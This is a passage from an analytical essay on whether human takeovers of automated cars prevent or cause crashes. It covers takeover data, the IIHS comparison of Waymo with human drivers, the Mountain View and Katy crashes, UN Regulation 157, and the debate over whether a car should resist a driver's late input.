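Nobody has published simulations like Waymo's for a large sample of private Level 2 drivers. Wang and Zhou collected the best record of these drivers' takeovers. In their data, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before in 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead.

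This result follows largely from how the comparison works and does not necessarily show that the drivers made things worse. When a car steadily closes on another, the time-to-collision is still falling when the system disengages, so the lowest value in the "before" period is usually the last one. If it then falls by even a hundredth of a second before the brakes take full effect, the lowest value "after" is smaller. The statistic mostly measures whether the danger stopped growing the instant the system switched off, which is rarely possible.

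For example, suppose a driver takes control 40 metres behind a slower vehicle while closing at 10 metres per second. The driver increases the braking evenly to 4 m/s² over one second, then holds it there. The time-to-collision falls from 4.0 seconds to 3.7 before it rises again, so this takeover counts among the 78.5%. Yet the driver never gets closer than about 23 metres, and the time-to-collision would have fallen just as far if the assistance system had braked the same way.

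Most of the conflicts ended soon afterwards. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the 2,031 conflicts ended within 2.1 seconds and about three-quarters within five. They counted a conflict as over once the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, or the time-to-collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. The estimate assumes that conflicts ended at the same pace when the recording lost track of the vehicle ahead, which may not be true because a vehicle can disappear from the recording by turning off the road.

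These recoveries don't show that the takeovers helped, because the assistance system might have braked in time too. In one approach that Wang and Zhou reconstructed, the system barely slowed the car until late, and then the driver took over and braked sharply. Two standard models of human driving, given the same data, would have started braking earlier. The takeover looks useful, but one illustrative case can't show how common such takeovers are.

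A better test would compare these conflicts with similar ones in which the driver left the system on. Wang and Zhou had 1,268 approaches without a takeover, which they used to study what prompts drivers to act. Comparing outcomes with and without a takeover would help, but drivers probably leave the system on when the car seems to be responding well enough, so the two groups would differ from the start.

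### Late takeovers and early ones

Little of this evidence concerns the last second before a crash. Wang and Zhou could measure time-to-collision after 3,662 of the takeovers they screened for danger. It fell below two seconds in only 142 of them, or about 4%.

The cases closest to late takeovers are the 323 in which the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. Even in these, half the drivers braked no harder than 3.3 m/s², and only 17% exceeded 5 m/s². A car on a dry road can brake at about 8 m/s², so most of these drivers could have braked much harder. They faced an urgent problem, but few were trying to escape an almost certain crash.

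The Phoenix paper doesn't give the time left at each takeover, so the 27 prevented contacts probably include early takeovers as well as late ones. The clearest late takeovers are the two in which the operator disengaged and the car still made contact. In simulation, both reduced the severity. That supports the idea that a takeover can make a crash less severe even when it comes too late to prevent it. But two cases can't show how often this happens, and a late takeover that changed nothing would appear among the actual contacts.

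A late takeover is more likely than an early one to be necessary, but less likely to work. In Phoenix, fewer than one takeover in a thousand avoided or softened a contact. As an invented example, if half of all last-second takeovers came when the car really was about to crash, and one in ten of those prevented the crash, then one late takeover in 20 would prevent a crash. That is far more than one in a thousand, even though most of the necessary ones would fail. Nobody has measured the real shares, and simulator experiments can't provide them because they usually present drivers with a hazard that the car can't handle by itself.

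### Driverless cars and the case for a backup

If automated cars now crash less often than people do, a human backup might seem unnecessary or even harmful. The best recent evidence on crash rates is a July 2026 study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. They compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024.

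The main difficulty was that automated-vehicle companies had to report almost any contact, while people often don't report even substantial crashes. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates from 1,692 federal reports, which left 977 incidents. They excluded incidents off public roads, those that weren't really crashes, and those in which a person had been driving manually for longer than a last-moment avoidance manoeuvre. They then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved driverless Waymo cars.

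Over about 50 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Their rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin the two rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

The researchers had to judge which crashes people would report, but they counted every uncertain case against Waymo. The comparison is weaker because their human figures cover whole urban areas, such as San Francisco together with Oakland, while Waymo operated in only part of each. The 81% reduction in injury crashes per mile is also partly due to empty cars, since nearly half of the Waymo cars in these crashes had nobody inside.

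The study can't establish much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but at the human rate only about 1.1 would be expected over that distance, and there would be none about one time in three. Favaro and colleagues call the general problem a "credibility paradox". Minor crashes are numerous enough to compare, but people under-report them, while serious crashes are well documented but too rare in automated cars. More data should help. Waymo's driverless total had reached 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*.

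The IIHS result is good evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than the average human driver where they operated, but a human backup could still make them safer. The study compares a car driving alone with a person driving alone, whereas the value of a backup depends on how the same car performs with and without one. Even a person who crashes three times as often as the car can improve its safety by catching mistakes that the car makes but people rarely make. The average human driver is also a low standard for a trained employee, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

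The study also doesn't show that a backup driver would help. Of the 89 Waymo crashes serious enough to count, 64 involved driverless cars and 25 involved supervised ones, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). But Waymo doesn't publish its supervised mileage, so nobody outside the company can calculate the supervised cars' crash rate.

Drivers on board may prevent some crashes in which the automated car would hit another vehicle, but the evidence is weak. Across all the companies, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 1 of 41 crashes with a driver on board, compared with 11 of 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. This fits the Phoenix data, in which operators avoided most collisions with crossing traffic but could not stop others from running into them. Another 12 crashes involved both a driver and a remote operator, and the automated car was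 the striking vehicle in three. Including them makes the comparison 4 of 53 against 11 of 64, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A backup also has fewer crashes to prevent as the software improves. In 28 of the 64 driverless crashes, the Waymo car was stopped, so a person could seldom have done much. If a backup had prevented half of the other 36, there would have been 0.36 fewer crashes per million miles. The operators in Phoenix disengaged at least 4,700 times per million miles. At that rate, backups would cause more crashes than they prevented if more than about one takeover in 13,000 led to a crash of this severity. Nobody knows how often takeovers do, but needless ones would have to be extremely safe for a backup to be worth having in a car this good.

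None of this applies to private drivers of Level 2 cars, which, as IIHS notes, carry different risks.

Better reporting would make it easier to tell whether safety drivers prevent crashes. Teoh and colleagues want companies to be required to publish their mileage by month and place, with separate totals for driverless and supervised operation. Researchers could then calculate each company's crash rates with and without a safety driver. They would still have to account for companies keeping safety drivers in the cars they trust least.

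## Takeovers that cause crashes, and rules that limit them

A person who takes over can cause a crash in three ways. They can react to a danger that the car was already handling, and handle it worse. They can avoid one object and hit another. Or they can make the wrong control input, such as pressing the accelerator instead of the brake. These can overlap, since a driver who swerves unnecessarily may also hit somebody in the next lane.

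No single remedy works for all three. A camera that checks whether the driver is looking at the road can prevent an accidental takeover by a stray elbow, but it can't prevent an attentive driver from making a bad decision. Two American crashes, one involving a safety driver and the other a private driver, show the difference.

### The Mountain View collision

In October 2018 a Waymo test car was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, in the middle of three lanes. According to Waymo's official crash report (2018), it was travelling at about 34 km/h when a car on its left began moving into its lane to get round a box truck. The safety driver took control "out of an abundance of caution" and started to change into the right-hand lane. A motorcycle was coming up behind at about 45 km/h.

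Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving*, a post by the company's chief executive, adds that the motorcyclist had just pulled out from behind the Waymo car to pass it on the right. The safety driver did not see the motorcycle, and the car's rear right bumper hit it, injuring the rider.

The motorcycle was probably only a few metres behind the car's rear corner when the driver began to steer. It was gaining on the car by about 3 metres per second, and a brisk swerve across a full lane takes about 1.2 seconds, so it would have gained less than 4 metres during the swerve. The driver might have seen it if he had glanced over his shoulder, but he was watching the car on the left and thought he had no time to spare.

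Waymo simulated what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. The company says the software was tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle and had correctly predicted what each would do. In the simulation, the Waymo car slowed down, moved slightly to one side within its lane and hit nothing.

This is plausible because a car travelling at 34 km/h and braking at 8 m/s² stops in under 6 metres, while a full lane change takes about 11 metres. Slowing down would also have made room for the merging car without moving the Waymo car into a lane its driver had not checked.

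However, all the evidence comes from Waymo. The post gives no simulated speeds or distances and does not explain how Waymo modelled the other driver's reaction. Waymo also had an interest in showing that its software would have done better than its employee. Waymo filed the official crash report too, as Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault* points out, so the report is not an independent check. On the form, Waymo ticked "Conventional Mode" for the car, so a count of only autonomous-mode crashes would miss this one.

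If the simulation is right, the takeover was unnecessary and caused the only collision. If it is wrong and the merging car would have hit the Waymo car, the safety driver replaced that collision with one that was probably worse. People are seldom badly hurt when two cars touch side by side at town speeds, but a motorcyclist has no bodywork for protection.

### The Katy crash

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 ran off a residential street in Katy, near Houston, Texas, and went through the front wall of a house at more than 110 km/h. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was in her front room. The driver, a private motorist who had been delivering food, was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system.

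In *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released on 15 July, the NTSB preliminarily found that the driver engaged the system and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The agency did not say why he pressed it and has not yet determined a probable cause.

The arrest affidavit gives more detail, but no court has tested its allegations. KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026) summarises it as saying that the car slowed almost to a stop and the driver pressed the accelerator to speed it up. Moments later the car signalled as it approached a left turn, but he pressed the pedal further. Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* reports that the steering wheel had begun to turn left, then turned right as the accelerator went down. The pedal reached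 100% within six seconds. The car hit the kerb at 117 km/h on a street with a 48 km/h limit. Investigators found no braking in the last minute, no stuck pedal and no mechanical fault.

None of this explains why he pressed the pedal. Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that he told police he had changed the music and eventually "passed out". Medical tests found no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack, and no alcohol or common street drugs, but they can't rule out a brief faint. The affidavit also mentions searches on his phone in May, including "tesla fsd too timid". A driver who found the system timid might well press the accelerator to speed it up, but that is a poor explanation for pressing it to the floor while heading towards a house.

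Tesla's head of artificial intelligence says the accelerator pedal was still down after the crash, according to ABC News' *Texas man charged with manslaughter in Tesla crash that killed a woman* (2026). If so, that is at least as consistent with a driver who was unconscious or thought he was braking as with one who wanted to speed.

It is also unclear who or what was steering. Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, writes that the NTSB's finding suggests the software was not to blame, and the headline says a human was steering. But the NTSB's statement mentions only the accelerator. Marquette Law School's *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* notes that, according to trial evidence in the *Benavides* case, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control but left automatic steering and emergency braking on. The writer isn't sure whether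 Full Self-Driving works the same way. If it does, "overrode" applies to the car's speed but not necessarily its direction.

Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter. He had not entered a plea by 16 July and was due in court in August, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family is suing him and Tesla, alleging that he was negligent and the system was defective. The NTSB and NHTSA are still investigating, and neither appears to have published anything further on the cause by early December 2026.

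Nothing made public so far suggests that the car in Katy was about to crash before the driver pressed the accelerator. If the affidavit is right, the car was about to make an ordinary left turn.

### Pressing the wrong pedal

Drivers find the pedals by feel, so a driver who means to brake can press the accelerator instead, an error called pedal misapplication. When the car speeds up, the driver's natural response is to press harder on what they believe is the brake, so the mistake can last until the crash.

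NHTSA once estimated that pedal errors cause about 16,000 crashes a year in the United States, well under 1% of the roughly six million that police record. The estimate covers all driving, so it doesn't show whether people press the wrong pedal more often when they take over from automation. They might, because a foot that has rested on the floor for half an hour starts from a less familiar position than one that has just come off the accelerator.

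Drivers rarely press the accelerator instead of the brake, but the mistake is very dangerous when time is short. Suppose a car is doing 50 km/h with a stationary obstacle 20 metres ahead. If the driver brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops with 8 metres to spare, but if the driver mistakenly accelerates at 3 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 64 km/h.

A data log alone cannot identify a pedal error, because a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake leaves much the same record as one who wants to go faster. The Katy data are compatible with a pedal error, but no investigator has said that one occurred. The gradual increase in pressure seems less typical of a driver stamping in panic on what they think is the brake, although a driver who kept pushing because the car wasn't slowing might also produce it.

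### What UN Regulation 157 allows

International rules already limit how a driver's input can affect some cars while they are driving themselves. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, a Level 3 function that can drive at up to 130 km/h. The function works only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation would not have applied in Mountain View or Katy, because the United States does not use UN vehicle regulations and neither car was on such a road.

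| What the driver does | Effect under the regulation |
|---|---|
| Steers | Overrides the car's steering if the input passes a threshold of force and duration |
| Brakes | Overrides the car's speed control if the driver brakes harder than the car is braking |
| Accelerates | May override the car's speed control, but must not make the system breach the regulation |
| Uses the off switch | Switches the system off, with safeguards against accidental use |
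| Makes any input that creates an imminent risk of collision | The car may reduce or suppress the input |
| Tries to switch off during an emergency manoeuvre | The car may delay the switch-off until the risk has passed |

The steering threshold has to vary with the driver's attention. The car checks whether the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task, so a manufacturer can require a firmer pull from a driver looking at a screen than from one watching the traffic. To switch the system off, the driver must also have control of the steering, for example by holding the wheel.

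The braking rule prevents one of the worst kinds of takeover, in which a driver brakes more gently than the car and turns a safe stop into a crash, as in the earlier example. Under this rule, the driver's gentler braking would not override the car's, and the car would still stop in time.

Whether the car may suppress a driver's input depends on how the regulation defines an imminent collision risk. The risk is imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² can't avoid the collision. With a stationary object ahead, the risk becomes imminent *v*/10 seconds before impact, where *v* is the speed in metres per second. At 108 km/h, that is three seconds, or 90 metres. The driver's input must also be what creates the risk. The car could resist if the driver pulled towards a lane in which the sensors had detected a motorcycle, but not merely because its software had calculated that no lane change was needed.

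Under the regulation, drivers may switch the system off in a critical situation. The system must not end an emergency manoeuvre by itself while the risk remains. The driver may end it, but the manufacturer may choose to delay the driver's override. Separate safety systems such as automatic emergency braking must stay on after the system is switched off.

Because the rules make suppressing a driver's input optional, two cars that both comply with them could respond differently to the same pull on the wheel. One could turn into the next lane while the other resisted. A driver who changes cars might not discover the difference until an emergency.

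### Recommendation 5

Britain's Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission considered the same problem in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), where the heading above Recommendation 5 refers to "dangerous interventions" by the user-in-charge. Some respondents to their consultation feared that this person might intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. They favoured the "offer and confirm" process that insurers had already recommended, in which the car would offer control and the person would have to confirm that they were taking it.

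The Commissions left the details to the rules for approving vehicles. They suggested that regulators might require cars to check the user's gaze and head movement, and to ignore steering below a threshold like the one in Regulation 157. In Recommendation 5, they asked the British government to work for UN safeguards against "unwitting take overs" and to include such safeguards in domestic approval.

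The proposed attention checks would address only some of the takeovers that cause crashes. They would probably catch an accidental takeover, such as when a person knocks the wheel while reaching for a bag. The safety driver in Mountain View would have passed them, because he took over deliberately while watching the traffic. The checks would also do little about a driver who watched the road but pressed the wrong pedal, though they might help with one who had fainted.

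In its *Response to Law Commission Consultation Paper 240 automated vehicles* (2019), the law firm Mills & Reeve objected to a proposal in the Commissions' first consultation paper. Under the proposal, a car would still count as driving itself if the user took control to reduce a risk that the car had created, but the accident happened anyway. Mills & Reeve argued that the user might be wrong about the risk and cause a crash that the car would have avoided, or make an unavoidable one worse. The manufacturer might then be blamed unfairly. Or nobody might be fully responsible, because the user was not legally the driver and the manufacturer could point to the user's input.

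The firm also argued that a person can rarely do anything with the controls that the car couldn't do itself, so an intervention helps only if the car is not going to make the same manoeuvre, which the person usually can't know. It gave the example of a driver who swerves off the road to avoid a collision that the car has calculated it can avoid by braking. Mills & Reeve suggested that the person might have to hold the controls for ten seconds before the car handed over control. For a car that had plainly malfunctioned, the firm would provide only a stop button.

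At 100 km/h a car covers 278 metres in ten seconds, so this would effectively ban last-second takeovers. That is consistent with the British definition of self-driving, which requires a car to be safe without anyone monitoring it. But the firm is confident because it believes a "clear, simple, straight-forward algorithm" could deal with virtually every situation on the road. The Tempe car's software failed before such an algorithm would have applied, because it could not identify what was in front of the car.

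A stop button is also too limited for some malfunctions. It was enough to avoid the UPS truck in Austin, but it would be little help if the car had stopped on a railway crossing or was about to stop in front of a lorry that couldn't brake in time.

### Should a car resist a late human input?

One argument for letting a car resist its driver's steering is that the car may have better information. A car with working sensors can monitor every side at once and has already planned its next movement. A person who has just grabbed the wheel may not have looked over their shoulder, as most drivers in the BMW experiment had not. If the car detects a motorcycle in the lane its driver is steering into, it is hard to defend letting the driver hit the rider out of respect for human control.

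Drivers already accept some machine control over their inputs. Stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding car pointing the right way, and brake assist increases the braking when a driver stamps on the pedal but doesn't press hard enough. Some cars cut engine power if the driver floors the accelerator with an obstacle just ahead. These systems usually help drivers do what they intend, but resisting a swerve stops them from doing so and therefore needs better evidence.

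The main objection to letting the car limit a takeover is that the car may be wrong. Drivers often take over because the software has missed something, and software that failed to detect a lorry could then stop the driver from avoiding it. Faulty data on the vehicle ahead were common in the rapid approaches that Wang and Zhou reviewed. Regulation 157 partly answers this objection by requiring the car to detect a collision that the driver's input would cause, since a car that has missed the lorry ahead may still correctly detect a motorcycle alongside.

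It can also be wrong about the motorcycle. Suppose that drivers make 1,000 late swerves, 100 of them into an occupied lane, and that half the swerves in each group are necessary because the car has missed something ahead. Suppose the car detects and blocks 95 of the 100 swerves into an occupied lane. About 48 of those were unnecessary, so blocking them prevents a crash. In the rest, the car hits whatever the driver was trying to avoid, and one collision replaces another. The benefit therefore has to be weighed against the necessary swerves into a clear lane that the car blocks by mistake:

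| Share of clear lanes the car wrongly treats as occupied | Crashes prevented | Crashes caused |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 48 | 4 or 5 |
| 10% | about 48 | 45 |
| 20% | about 48 | 90 |

These invented numbers illustrate how a car that blocks almost every dangerous swerve can still do more harm than good. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. Dirt or fog that hides a lorry from the sensors may also produce a false object in the next lane, so the car could wrongly block swerves most often when drivers most need to make them.

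Automation can override people because of bad data, as it did in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. A faulty sensor reading led flight-control software to push each plane's nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it, and 346 people died in the two crashes. If a car resisted a swerve, it would do so for only a second or two, but a driver with a second left has no time to find out why the wheel is stiff or how to overcome it.

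One argument for human authority is that drivers who know the wheel always works can at least predict what their steering will do. Another is that a person has to be able to stop a machine that has gone wrong. The introduction to Regulation 157 says the driver can override the system at any time, but the regulation lets the manufacturer make an exception when the driver's input would itself cause a collision. The exception seems justified if the sensors are good and the car can also deal with whatever the driver was trying to avoid. In the Mountain View crash, resisting the driver's swerve would have helped only if the car had also slowed for the merging vehicle, which Waymo says it would have done.

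Limiting the accelerator is easier to justify than limiting the steering, because a driver seldom needs full power to escape a crash. Some drivers do, such as the professional tester near Shanghai whose car braked for a broken sign. A car could let him accelerate but block acceleration to more than twice the speed limit on a street that ended just ahead. Such a limit might have saved Martha Avila whether the driver was confused, unconscious or impatient. It would depend on an accurate map and speed limit, but an error would usually reduce only the driver's acceleration and leave steering and braking unaffected.

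Letting the software resist a takeover is hardest to justify in test cars, which carry a safety driver because the company doesn't yet trust the software. A robotaxi company could more safely prevent collisions like the one in Mountain View by training its drivers to brake before they change lanes, or by adding a warning when another vehicle is alongside.

Resistance also makes it harder to assign responsibility for a crash, especially in a Level 2 car. It would be unfair to hold the driver responsible if the car had blocked the input that would have prevented the crash. Yet a car that carries out every input leaves the problem Mills & Reeve described, in which the manufacturer and the person can each blame the other. Manufacturers could make these disputes easier to settle by recording both the driver's input and how much of it the car carried out. If a log showed only the final wheel angle,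 a driver who had tried to swerve could look like one who had done nothing.
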